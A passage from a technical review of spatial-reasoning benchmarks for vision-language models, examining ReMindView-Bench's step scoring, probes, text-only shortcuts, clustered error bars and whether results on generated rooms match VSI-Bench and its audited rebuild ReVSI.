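Xue and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of three Qwen2.5-VL models. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the three written steps before the final answer. Each judge received the steps and metadata listing the objects visible in each picture and the true directions between cameras and objects. It then worked out what percentage of the spatial relations stated in each step were correct, and Xue and colleagues averaged the three judges' results. They instructed the judges to ignore the final answer and the quality of the writing.

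| Model | Final answer | Describing pictures | Relating pictures | Reasoning about the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Right | 73.2% | 43.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Wrong | 68.7% | 31.4% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Right | 76.1% | 58.2% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Wrong | 72.5% | 43.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Right | 81.9% | 63.5% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Wrong | 76.8% | 44.2% | 24.6% |

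Xue and colleagues conclude that the models perceive single pictures well but fail when they have to combine them. The 32B model's results fit this, since the scores for its right and wrong answers differ by only 5 points in the first step but by 19 in the second.

The low scores in the third step are weaker evidence of poor reasoning, because errors from earlier steps carry into it. To relate the lamp in one picture to the bookcase in another, a model needs a correct relation from each picture and the correct relation between the cameras. If errors were independent, all three would be correct in 43 percent of the 32B model's right answers (0.819 × 0.819 × 0.635) and 26 percent of its wrong ones. The judges' scores for the third step are 38.8 and 24.6 percent, respectively. The estimate is crude, since many questions need fewer relations and two errors can cancel out, but the third step may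 add few errors of its own.

The second step also differs between the two camera patterns. In view-centric sets, the model only has to repeat the turns given in the instructions. View-centric questions make up about 40 percent of the benchmark if questions that can occur in both patterns are split evenly. A model that copied the turns correctly should therefore score at least 40 percent on this step overall, yet the 3B model scored 31.4 percent when its final answer was wrong. Either the judged sample contained few view-centric sets, or the model failed to copy the turns, or the judges marked correct copies as wrong. Separate scores for the two patterns would settle this.

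The judges score only what a model states, and they skip objects that match nothing on the list of visible objects. A model can therefore omit a lamp or invent a second sofa without losing points. The 81.9 percent for describing pictures measures how accurate the scored statements are, but not how complete the descriptions are.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Even when Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered correctly, more than 60 percent of the relations it stated in the third step were wrong. Guessing probably explains much of this. The model's overall accuracy is 37.5 percent, compared with a calculated chance level of 31.9 percent. By the formula for chance correction, it guessed on about 92 percent of the questions, and nearly four in five of its correct answers were guesses.

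Some wrong statements also don't affect the final answer. A model can misplace the window and still locate the lamp correctly, or reverse left and right twice and end up with the correct direction. The step scores do not distinguish these errors from ones that change the answer.

Tests with real photographs give similar results. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used 899 questions with scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture and their relations. A language model judged whether the reasoning of nine VLMs was faithful to these graphs. Four of the models answered at least 79 percent of the questions correctly, but their "shortcut rates", which measure right answers with unfaithful reasoning, were above 39 percent. Almost all the questions were yes-or-no, and "yes" was correct for 63 percent of them, so a model could often be right without following the relations.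 In the odd-one-out test by Cao and colleagues, right answers also often lacked an adequate explanation.

Models tend to answer more accurately when their reasoning matches the picture. *Trace, Verify, and Correct* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5-8B was right 51.1 percent of the time when the picture supported all of its written evidence and 34.4 percent of the time when the picture contradicted some of that evidence. Part of this gap may exist because hard pictures cause errors in both the evidence and the answer.

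One remedy is to credit a right answer only when the reasoning behind it is sound. *DynaSolidGeo* (2025), a test of solid geometry, does this with "process-qualified accuracy", which requires a reasoning score of at least 0.75 out of 1. On ReMindView-Bench, such a measure would remove many lucky guesses, but it would also penalise a model that reasons correctly and writes little of its reasoning down.

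### How reliable the judges are

The judges have an easier task than the models because they get the layout as text. They still have to recognise that "couch" and "sofa" mean the same object, and sometimes have to convert a relation from one viewpoint to another. All three judges scored below 45 percent on ReMindView-Bench itself, so they may get some of these conversions wrong.

Xue and colleagues do not report comparing the judges' scores with human scores. Using three judges reduces the effect of any one model's quirks but does not remove errors that all three share. *SpatiaLQA* (2026), a test of multi-step spatial tasks, found that scores varied significantly with the model used as the judge.

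Other projects have measured their judges' error. Sousa and colleagues had people annotate 198 items and found that their judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. A second judge from another company ranked the nine models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.88. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which is not about spatial tasks, a judge and human annotators agreed on 89.3 percent of 664 decisions about whether a response met a criterion. When both linked the criterion to a particular step, they chose the same step 80.7 percent of the time. It therefore seems harder to identify the faulty step than to notice that a response has a fault.

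A conventional program could replace the judges if models had to state positions in a fixed form, such as the coordinates in *Theory of Space*.

### Consistency and confidence

Xue and colleagues also gave each model the pictures and its own reasoning and answer, and asked whether the answer followed from the reasoning. They call this self-consistency prompting, although "self-consistency" usually means generating several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer. Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged 83.6 percent of its right answers and 54.2 percent of its wrong ones to be consistent with its reasoning. The 3B model's figures were 64.8 and 32.5 percent.

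An answer is consistent if it follows from the model's reasoning, even if that reasoning is false. If a model mistakes the sofa's front for its back and then correctly works out the direction from that mistake, its answer is wrong but consistent. The 32B model labelled over half of its own wrong answers consistent, which would mean the error came before the final step. But the model was given the pictures and question again, so it may have labelled answers consistent because it rated them correct.

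The sample seems unrepresentative. The 32B model judged 68.4 percent of all its answers consistent, which is possible only if about 48 percent were right, well above its accuracy on the full benchmark. Xue and colleagues may have chosen roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which would not affect the separate percentages for each group.

Their other measure is entropy, which shows how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (words or parts of words):

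H = −Σ p log₂ p

If four tokens each have a probability of 25 percent, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Xue and colleagues averaged the entropy over each reasoning step and found that the average was lower when the final answer was right, for all three model sizes.

Entropy could therefore help flag unreliable answers, but as Xue and colleagues note, it does not identify the cause of an error. A model that splits its probability between "couch" and "sofa" has high entropy even if it has located the object correctly. Crowded rooms may also both raise entropy and lower accuracy.

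### What the probe measures

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from another model's internal signals. If it succeeds, the signals contain information about that thing. Xue and colleagues report that a "linear probe" shows the model losing task-relevant information with each reasoning step, but their method does not support this conclusion.

The probe is a neural network with four layers, whereas a linear probe only computes weighted sums. More importantly, the four-layer probe was trained to predict the model's own answer, rather than the true layout, from the model's scores for possible next tokens at the end of each step. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from step to step.

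If a model ignored the pictures and always answered "A", the probe could predict its answer perfectly, so the loss would be close to zero even though the model had no spatial information. The probe would have a high loss on a model that represented the room correctly but chose its answer letter only at the very end.

Larger models had higher losses but answered more questions correctly, which also suggests that the loss does not measure missing spatial information. Xue and colleagues suggest that the larger models' representations are more abstract. If so, the loss can rise for reasons other than forgetting.

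### Probes for true positions

A probe for spatial information would have to predict the metadata. A researcher could take the model's internal activations for the lamp, h, and train a linear probe to predict its true position relative to the sofa:

(x, y) = Wh + b

Here W is a table of weights and b a constant offset, both learned from training rooms. The test would then use new rooms with different objects, so that the probe could not rely on where lamps usually stand. If the probe's error increased from the first written step to the third, the model would be losing position information, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

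Wang and Gao (2026), from the same Pittsburgh group, trained probes of this kind in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B several views of scenes with 6 to 12 coloured shapes. The probes recovered colour and shape almost perfectly but position only partly. After Wang and Gao removed the signals tied to an object's identity, a layout resembling the real one appeared in the middle layers. They conclude that the models represent the layout but colour and shape overshadow it.

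In a behavioural test, exchanging the objects' colours changed 41.0 percent of the answers about distance order, almost as many as moving the objects did (48.6 percent). This suggests that the models confuse an object's appearance with its position, although some answers should change if the questions name objects by colour, as in "the red cube", because exchanging colours then changes which position the question is about.

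*SpatialProbe* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on single pictures of objects on a table. Its linear probes predicted categories such as left or right, near or far, and the direction an object faces. It tested the probes on objects absent from the training questions. The scores below are percentages corrected for chance.

| Property | Probe, from image input to answer | Models' own answers |
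|---|---|---|
| Position | 84–94 | 51 |
| Facing direction | 49–58 | 15 |
| Whether two shapes fit together | 19–20 at the image stage, 4–5 near the answer | 0 |

Position information stays readable up to the answer, but the models use only part of it. Shape information is weak from the start and mostly disappears. The probes separated objects facing towards or away from the camera much better than those facing left or right, which could make it hard for the models to take the perspective of a sofa seen from the side.

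A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Yang and colleagues changed the activations and checked whether the answers changed accordingly. For questions about above and below, changing the object's image signals moved answers towards the new position 37 points more often than a random change of the same size. But when a rotation was described in words, the models marked the object as changed without updating its direction. They answered as if every rotation were a half turn, which resembles the errors in the perspective-taking tests.

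Min and colleagues compared the activations for pairs of questions that differ only in the order of the objects. If a model represents distance consistently, swapping the objects should shift the activations in a similar direction each time. In every model, these shifts were less consistent for distance than for left and right or above and below. Models with more consistent distance shifts tended to do better on pictures where the farther object appears lower.

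### Whether the written steps show the real error

A model can represent something correctly and still get it wrong in its written reasoning. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, studied questions with two possible answers, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. In three open models, a probe identified the true order with 88 to 93 percent accuracy at the word where the model stated a relation, even when the statement was false. A false statement in the first step of ReMindView-Bench therefore doesn't prove that the model misperceived the picture.

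Once the statement is written, however, it strongly affects the answer. Zhang mirrored photographs so that left and right were reversed. On a scale where 100 means answers fully follow the picture, seven open models averaged 69.6 when they answered directly. They averaged 3.4 when their own reasoning about the original photograph was kept with its conclusion removed. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did check the picture again in a similar test with overlapping shapes. Step scores from Qwen2.5-VL may therefore be a poor guide to how these newer models reach their answers.

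Asking a model to reason in steps can also change its accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that step-by-step instructions lowered accuracy by about 3 percent on average across a range of models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over 13 benchmarks fell from 62.7 to 59.7 percent, while the averages for GPT-4o and GPT-5 changed by less than one point. When given a blank grey picture and the option "cannot determine", Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76 percent of the time when answering directly, but only 43 percent when reasoning in steps.

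The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) changed the position signal attached to an object's name in ten models. When the prompt said "think step by step", the change had almost no immediate effect on the answer choice in eight of the models, but it had an effect in all ten when the prompt instructed them to describe where the object is. ReMindView-Bench's first step resembles the instruction to describe the object's location, so its format may do less harm than a general request to reason. Xue and colleagues do not report scores for direct answers, which are needed to tell whether the format helps or hurts.

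A more direct way to find the faulty step is to correct a step and see whether accuracy improves. When Zhang replaced the first relation a model wrote with the true one, five of six models scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered directly. The sixth, Molmo-7B, scored 12 points lower, and most of its losses in the study came from drawing the wrong conclusion from a true statement. A researcher could use ReMindView-Bench's metadata to replace a model's description of the pictures with a correct one and let the model continue, then do the same for the camera positions. The increase in accuracy after each correction would show how much mistakes at that step had lowered the model's score.

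## Scoring without seeing, and how precise the scores are

Correcting a model's steps can show where it goes wrong, but a model can also answer correctly without using the images. It can do this by relying on a non-visual shortcut, which is a pattern in the questions or answers. Questions about generated rooms are prone to such patterns because the same rules arrange every room and the same templates produce every question.

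### How generators leave patterns

The default rules in InfiniBench's appendix (Wang et al.) require exactly one sink, one toilet and one mirror in each bathroom. The solver gets a better score for placing the mirror near the sink and the toilet far from it. A model that has learned this could often name the object nearest to the mirror without seeing the room.

The dining room rules allow three to six chairs at a table. Suppose a test asks for the number of chairs and the four possible counts are equally common. Under InfiniBench's partial-credit scoring, a model that always answers "five" would get full credit for five chairs, 70 percent for six, 50 percent for four and nothing for three, for an average of 55 percent. With few irrelevant objects in the room, three of the five models that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 53 and 57 percent on counting. Their questions cover many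 other objects, and users can request other numbers of chairs, so these models were not necessarily guessing. But without a baseline for constant answers, readers cannot tell how much of such a score depends on what the model sees.

Templates add to the problem because a model trained on similar questions can learn which objects, picture numbers and directions tend to go with which answers. ReMindView-Bench uses each of its templates about 2,300 times, changing only these details.

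*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. Knowledge-based shortcuts come from what a model learned before the test. For example, it can estimate the height of a fridge because most fridges are about equally tall. Statistical shortcuts come from skewed answers in the benchmark. In VSI-Bench, the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of their 64 appearances, and bookcases in none of their 42.

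The two kinds need different tests because a model can use its general knowledge on any benchmark, but it can use a skewed answer distribution only after seeing enough questions from the same source.

### Taking the pictures away

A blind test runs a model on the questions without the images. If the model still scores well above chance, it can answer some of the questions from the text alone. Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes*, using questions about street scenes photographed by several cameras on a car. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.8 percent with the pictures and 53.8 percent without them, while chance was about 37.5 percent. More than three quarters of their margin over chance remained without the pictures, even though the researchers had tried to leave out questions that could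 be answered from general knowledge.

Some researchers replace each picture with a plain grey one instead of removing it. Kancheti and colleagues found that GThinker, a model trained to reason about images, still scored 44 percent on spatial questions with grey pictures.

A single blind score can hide large differences between types of question. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViewSpatial-Bench questions about where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. They reduced each question to two opposite answers and also tested the model with real pictures that did not belong to the question. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the scores for the two answers, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50 percent.

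| Answers | Correct picture | Grey picture | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Above or below | 69.8% | 70.3% | 68.6% |
| Front or behind | 31.6% | 46.3% | 45.7% |

The model evidently used the picture to tell left from right. For above and below, it did equally well without the picture. Liao and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to answer "above", but that tendency alone would yield 50 percent. The accuracy beyond that must come from the wording, for example because a ceiling lamp is usually above a table. For front and behind, the picture made the model worse than guessing, so it was using something in the image but drawing the opposite conclusion from it. Rewording the answers as "closer" and "farther" did not fix this.

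Liao and colleagues found the same three patterns across 14 models, although mainly the larger ones reversed front and behind. ReMindView-Bench has no questions about above and below, so it avoids the pattern most open to blind guessing. Models could still score below chance on its questions about front and behind.

A probe distinguished "above" from "below" in the model's internal signals with 94 percent accuracy, although the model's answers did not depend on the picture. If many answers can be guessed from the object names, a probe can succeed using the names alone. Running the same probe on grey pictures would show how much of its accuracy comes from vision.

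### Training on the test set

An ordinary blind test can miss statistical shortcuts, because the model has not seen the benchmark's other answers. Brown and colleagues therefore propose the Test-set Stress-Test, which measures how much a model can learn from the text of the benchmark itself:

1. Split the questions at random into five equal parts.
2. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the parts.
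3. Test it on the fifth part, whose answers it has not seen.
4. Start again from the original model with a different part held out, until every part has had its turn.
5. Average the results and subtract the score of the same model without this training.

For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Answers to numerical questions earn partial credit. The whole procedure takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions on one high-end graphics processor.

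| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (indoor video) | 24.7% | 42.7% | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (general vision) | 47.3% | 60.3% | 13.1 |
| MMStar (selected to require images) | 24.2% | 29.5% | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video) | 29.2% | 33.4% | 4.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which use templates, have by far the largest gains. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions alone, the untrained model scored 25.5 percent, almost the same as on MMStar, so the two would have looked about equally safe in a blind test. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

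MMMU has the opposite problem. Training on its text taught the model almost nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures, probably by using general knowledge.

The model could have gained on VSI-Bench by learning a fact about a room from one question, such as that it has two chairs, and using it to answer another. Brown and colleagues checked this by keeping all questions about a scene in the same part of the data, and the gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Grouping by room would matter more for ReMindView-Bench, which has about 500 questions per room. A text-only model could learn much of a room's layout from 400 of them and use it to answer the other 100.

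Brown and colleagues also trained a simpler program, a random forest, to find which patterns matter. On questions about object size, it scored 61.4 percent, almost entirely by predicting the typical size of each kind of object. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so seeing one does little to improve an estimate of its size. Ceiling lights average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm, which makes them much better test objects.

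Models are not normally trained on the test answers, so the stress-test score does not predict how they will do. But they can learn the same patterns from training data made by the same generator. When Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made like VSI-Bench's but from other scenes, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Because the model gained almost as much without the video, the 20.4-point rise alone is weak evidence that its spatial reasoning became much better.

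### Removing the easiest questions to guess

Brown and colleagues then made a pruned version, VSI-Bench-Debiased. They wrote filters for each type of question that remove those with predictable answers, such as objects close to the usual size for their kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. These are the scores of the trained LLaVA-Video-7B on both versions:

| | With video | Without video | Difference |
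|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 points |
| Pruned | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.7 points |

The fall in the blind score is partly inevitable, since the filters target questions that are easy to guess. The wider gap is better evidence, because removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average. For Cambrian-S, the gap widened from 19.2 to 26.0 points. For five other models, it changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points, probably because most of them had learned fewer of the patterns.

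The pruned version also keeps 212 of the 217 easy direction questions but only 54 of the 378 medium ones, so part of any change in a model's score comes from the different mix of questions. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test after pruning, and they warn that removing questions can create new patterns. For example, if "2" is too common an answer and a filter removes most of the questions with that answer, "3" may become the best guess.

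### When the layout of the options gives the answer away

The coloured-cube test described earlier, which uses block objects instead of rooms, was also run without the pictures. Three models then gave the same answer to every question in some tasks. When asked how many levels of an object were visible, they always answered "3" and were right 43 percent of the time.

The same researchers turned the question of how many cubes an object contains into multiple choice and deliberately made the third of five options correct every time. Gemma4-31B scored 100 percent without pictures by always choosing the third option. With pictures, accuracy across 12 open models was on average 39 points higher than when they were asked for the number directly. Five options make guessing easier in any case, but the perfect score without pictures shows that a model can answer every question correctly using only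 the position of the correct option.

The correct number was also the middle one, so shuffling the options would not stop a model from scoring well by picking middle values. The wrong numbers would also have to vary, so that the correct one is sometimes the smallest or largest.

A blind test cannot detect shortcuts that need the picture, such as the height clue for distance. According to *Sophon* (2026), open models that score 85 to 94 percent on older spatial tests fall to chance on simple geometric questions without familiar objects, scenes and textures. On the older tests, those models may have used the pictures to recognise typical scenes instead of working out where things were.

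### What ReMindView-Bench and InfiniBench report

Xue and colleagues report a random-guessing baseline for ReMindView-Bench but no blind test. Wang and colleagues report no blind test for InfiniBench either. This leaves open how much of either benchmark a model could answer from the text alone.

A model might be able to answer many of ReMindView-Bench's questions without seeing the pictures. If the four pictures around an object are always numbered in the same order, a model could use the numbers to infer directions as well as which picture was taken farthest away. For example, picture 2 would always be taken from the front-right of picture 1. The numbers would then be enough to answer nearly all of the 10,000 questions about camera positions.

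The instructions for object-centric sets contain an example with this arrangement. In it, the second picture is taken from the front-right of the first, and the third from the front-right of the second. The third is also in front of the first. These relations fit four cameras numbered anticlockwise. If the benchmark uses that order throughout, the instructions gave every model part of the answers.

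A program that got all the camera questions right this way and guessed on the rest would score about 45 percent, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 43.1 percent with the pictures. Gemini scored only 41.5 percent on camera positions, so it cannot have relied on the numbers consistently. But InternVL3.5-2B and SpatialVLM, which were close to chance on most other questions, scored 39.7 and 38.9 percent on these, more than GPT-4o's 37.8 percent, so they may have picked up part of the pattern. Running the models again with the pictures shuffled would show whether they did.

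### How many independent questions there are

Even without shortcuts, a score is only an estimate of how a model would do on other rooms. With 50,000 questions, the estimate looks very precise. If every question were independent, the 95 percent margin of error for Gemini's score would be

1.96 × √(0.431 × 0.569 / 50,000) = 0.0043

or ±0.4 points. But the questions come from only 100 rooms. If a model mistakes a bookcase for a cupboard, it may get dozens of questions about that room wrong for the same reason.

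The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per room. The correlation ρ measures how much more alike the results are within a room than between rooms. At ρ = 0, sharing a room makes no difference, and at ρ = 1, a model gets either all of a room's questions right or all of them wrong. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions.

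With 500 questions per room and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95, so the benchmark's scores are about as precise as scores from 1,900 independent questions. Xue and colleagues do not report ρ, so the values in the table are only illustrations.

| ρ | Equivalent independent questions | Margin of error for Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | ±0.4 points |
| 0.01 | 8,300 | ±1.1 points |
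| 0.05 | 1,900 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.10 | 980 | ±3.1 points |

Even a correlation of 0.05 means that Gemini's accuracy would vary between rooms with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so it would score between 32 and 54 percent in roughly two thirds of them. Differences in furniture and clutter could plausibly cause that much variation, although the accuracy of a model that mostly guesses would vary less.

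Such corrections are standard in survey research but still uncommon in AI testing. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, cites cases from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) in which correcting for related results more than tripled the margin of error. At ρ = 0.05, the correction would make ReMindView-Bench's margin five times as wide.

The 1.1-point gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B may be noise, but the 38-point gap between Gemini and people is far larger than any plausible margin of error. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 33.8 percent, less than 2 points above the calculated chance level, so it may not have done better than guessing.

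### The small human sample

People scored 81.5 percent on the 660-question sample, with a margin of error of about ±3 points. Clustering matters little because each room has only about seven questions. A within-room correlation of ρ = 0.05 would widen the margin to ±3.3 points. Differences between people add further uncertainty, since one careless participant can affect many answers.

With 30 questions per template, the score for each template has a margin of error of about ±14 points. If people scored 80 percent on one template and 90 percent on another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

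The usual formula is also unreliable for so few questions. If people answered 29 of 30 questions correctly, it would give a range of 90 to 103 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the formula for fewer than a few hundred questions. The Wilson interval, an alternative that cannot exceed 100 percent, gives a range of 83 to 99 percent here.

Margins of error do not account for mistakes in a table, and the problem with the cross-frame figures also affects Gemini's results on the 660 questions. With both camera patterns, its cross-frame and single-picture scores on these questions are exactly 5.0 points lower than on the full benchmark, yet its averages differ by less than one point. On the object-centric questions, both scores (40.8 and 36.2 percent) are below the overall score of 44.8 percent, which is impossible.

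### Better questions and honest error bars

The easiest remedy is to balance the answers. A program can count how often each object, direction and option letter is correct in each template, then discard or replace questions until no answer is a better guess than the others. It can also vary the rooms. If sofas face the television in only half of them, a model has to look at the scene to find out what is in front of the sofa.

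Mirrored rooms are a stricter check. The software reflects the whole room and renders it again, and the model gets the same question. A lamp that was on the left is now on the right, but the text is the same, so a model that ignores the pictures and always answers the same text in the same way cannot be right both times. VQA v2, a test based on photographs, similarly pairs each question with two pictures that lead to different answers.

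Mirroring does not change distances or reverse front and behind. For questions about these, the program could swap two objects or turn the sofa around. *ReVSI* instead removes the evidence from its videos.

Using new rooms prevents a model from relying on memorised answers, but rooms made with the same rules have the same patterns. Adding rooms also improves precision more than adding questions to existing rooms. With ρ = 0.05, 50,000 questions spread over 500 rooms would give scores as precise as about 8,400 independent questions would. Doubling the number of questions in the existing 100 rooms would raise the equivalent number of independent questions only from about 1,930 to 1,960. At ten minutes per room, one machine would take about three and a half days to generate 500 rooms. Mirrored copies should count as the same room because they are difficult in nearly all the same ways.

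Researchers can calculate error bars by room without choosing a value for ρ. They take the standard deviation of the 100 rooms' accuracies and divide it by 10, the square root of the number of rooms. A standard deviation of 11 points gives a standard error of 1.1 and a margin of about ±2.2 points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends statistical models that also divide the variation in scores among several sources and estimate the difficulty of each question. For ReMindView-Bench, the sources could include the room, the set of pictures and the template.

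The margin of error also depends on which scores are compared. The scores for sparse and dense rooms come from two separate sets of 50 rooms, so with ρ = 0.05, a difference of less than about 4.4 points between them could be chance. Direction and distance questions are asked in the same rooms, so a researcher can subtract one score from the other within each room and calculate the margin from the spread of those differences. A room that is hard for both types of question then has little effect on the result.

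## Whether results carry over to real rooms

Testing on more generated rooms makes a benchmark's scores more precise only as estimates of performance on other rooms from the same generator. How closely the results must match those from real rooms depends on their use. Someone choosing between two models needs the same model to score higher in both generated and real rooms. Someone measuring how much clutter lowers accuracy needs the drop to be the same size in both. Someone training a model on generated rooms only needs the training to improve its performance on real images.

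These are separate questions, and the evidence on them is uneven. Several studies have measured the effect of training, but rankings have been compared only indirectly, and almost no studies compare the size of an effect in generated and real rooms.

### Do models rank alike?

The direct test would be to ask the same models the same kinds of question about generated and real rooms, then compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if both sets rank the models identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Neither Xue and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues did this for their benchmarks, and nobody appears to have published such a correlation for furnished rooms.

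Researchers disagree about whether performance on synthetic images carries over to real scenes. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025), which presents a test made from real pictures, states that it does not do so reliably. *BYO-Eval* (2025) tested a much simpler task, counting between one and eight chess pieces, and found that most models gave closely matching results on rendered pictures and on photographs of the same positions rebuilt with real pieces. But this comparison was made separately for each model, so it does not show that models rank in the same order on both sets. Counting pieces also requires no reference frame.

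The closest thing to a comparison of rankings uses image encoders, the components that turn a picture into internal signals, instead of complete VLMs. In *SpaRRTa*, Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested 13 encoders on rendered outdoor scenes, such as a forest and a city. A probe used the signals to predict whether one object was left of, right of, in front of or behind another, as seen by a person in the scene. The researchers then repeated the task with 1,000 photographs of three Lego objects.

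They do not report a rank correlation, but their tables have enough data to calculate one. The correlation between encoder rankings on the rendered scenes and on the photographs is about 0.6 for probes trained on rendered scenes before adapting to the photographs, and about 0.25 for probes trained only on the photographs. The higher figure depends heavily on CLIP and DeiT, the two encoders that rank last on both sets. Without them, the correlation among the other 11 encoders is below 0.4.

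The encoders' ranking on the photographs is also uncertain. The test set has only about 100 photographs, so each score has a margin of error of almost 10 points, and 12 of the 13 encoders scored between 51 and 67 percent. These results are compatible with either strong or weak agreement between the rankings.

### VSI-Bench and its errors

A comparison also needs a good test of real rooms, and the usual choice is VSI-Bench. It has 5,130 questions about videos of 288 real indoor scenes from three collections of 3D scans. In four of its eight tasks, the model gives a number for the count of one kind of object, the distance between two objects, the size of an object or the size of the room. The other four are multiple choice and cover relative distance, relative direction, route planning and order of appearance.

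*ReVSI*, an audit and rebuilt version of VSI-Bench presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found two kinds of fault in this standard. One arises because annotators labelled 3D reconstructions made from scans, rather than the videos that models see. A reconstruction can lack an object that is plainly visible in the video, or show it so roughly that an annotator gives it the wrong name or size.

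The researchers inspected every question about counts, object sizes and room sizes. They found doors and windows with implausible heights. Some counting questions were ambiguous about what to count as one object, as with shoes. Room areas were often wrong because a program had computed them from noisy reconstructions or because the space had no clear boundary, as in a library.

The other fault is that VSI-Bench's answers assume the model sees the whole video, which often has thousands of frames, but researchers usually give models a small, evenly spaced selection. Suppose a lamp is in view for two seconds of a 90-second video. With 16 frames, one every 5.6 seconds, the chance that any of them shows the lamp is about 36 percent. With 64 frames, one every 1.4 seconds, at least one must show it.

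If no frame shows the lamp, a question about its position cannot be answered. A counting question can still be answerable but have the wrong stored answer, for example if the room has four chairs and the selected frames show only three. The problem is worst with fewer than 32 frames, which many studies use. Questions about order of appearance are still badly affected at 64 frames, the minimum the researchers recommend.

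To build their replacement, they relabelled 381 scenes from five collections, checking the 3D models against the videos. The replacement has 5,365 objects with 504 labels, compared with 3,185 objects and 65 labels in VSI-Bench. They wrote separate sets of questions and answers for 16, 32, 64 and all frames, and had people check every question. They also dropped the order-of-appearance task.

### How the scores changed

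The table shows average scores in percent on the seven tasks that both versions include. The published VSI-Bench averages for some models also seem to include the order-of-appearance task, so the VSI-Bench averages here are recalculated from the task scores.

| Model | VSI-Bench | *ReVSI* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.2 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.6 | 57.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 60.8 | 54.1 |
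| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.8 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4 | 47.9 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 39.7 | 37.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.3 | 30.3 |
| Cambrian-S-7B (trained for spatial tasks) | 65.7 | 49.1 |

All three commercial models improved and all the open ones did worse. Cambrian-S-7B went from first place to a tie for sixth. For the nine general models, the rank correlation between the two versions is 0.57, but it falls to 0.07 without the two LLaVA-Video models, which rank last of the nine on both.

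The rankings of the other seven models therefore hardly match between two tests that both use real rooms and the same kinds of question. If a generated benchmark ranked models differently from VSI-Bench, that alone would be weak evidence against the generated benchmark.

Part of the change comes from different chance levels. For relative direction, random guessing scores 36.1 percent on VSI-Bench but 26.8 percent on *ReVSI*. Corrected for chance, Gemini 3 Pro's direction score is almost the same on both, at 39 and 40 percent. Qwen3-VL-32B's score falls from 36 to 10 percent, so its apparent skill on VSI-Bench depended much more on that benchmark's questions.

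On VSI-Bench's counting questions, the four Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models scored between 70 and 74 percent, well above the 62.1 percent baseline of always giving the most common answer. On ReVSI's counting questions, they scored between 40 and 47 percent, below that baseline's 52.2 percent.

Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to skill. Most models did better at estimating distances in metres on the new version, which leaves out distances under 1 m and adds longer ones. Under the partial-credit scoring, an estimate that is off by 20 cm earns 20 percent of the credit for a distance of 0.5 m but 90 percent for one of 4 m. The new version also changed the scenes and the balance of answers. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions therefore doesn't measure the effect of the labelling errors alone.

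### Videos with the evidence removed
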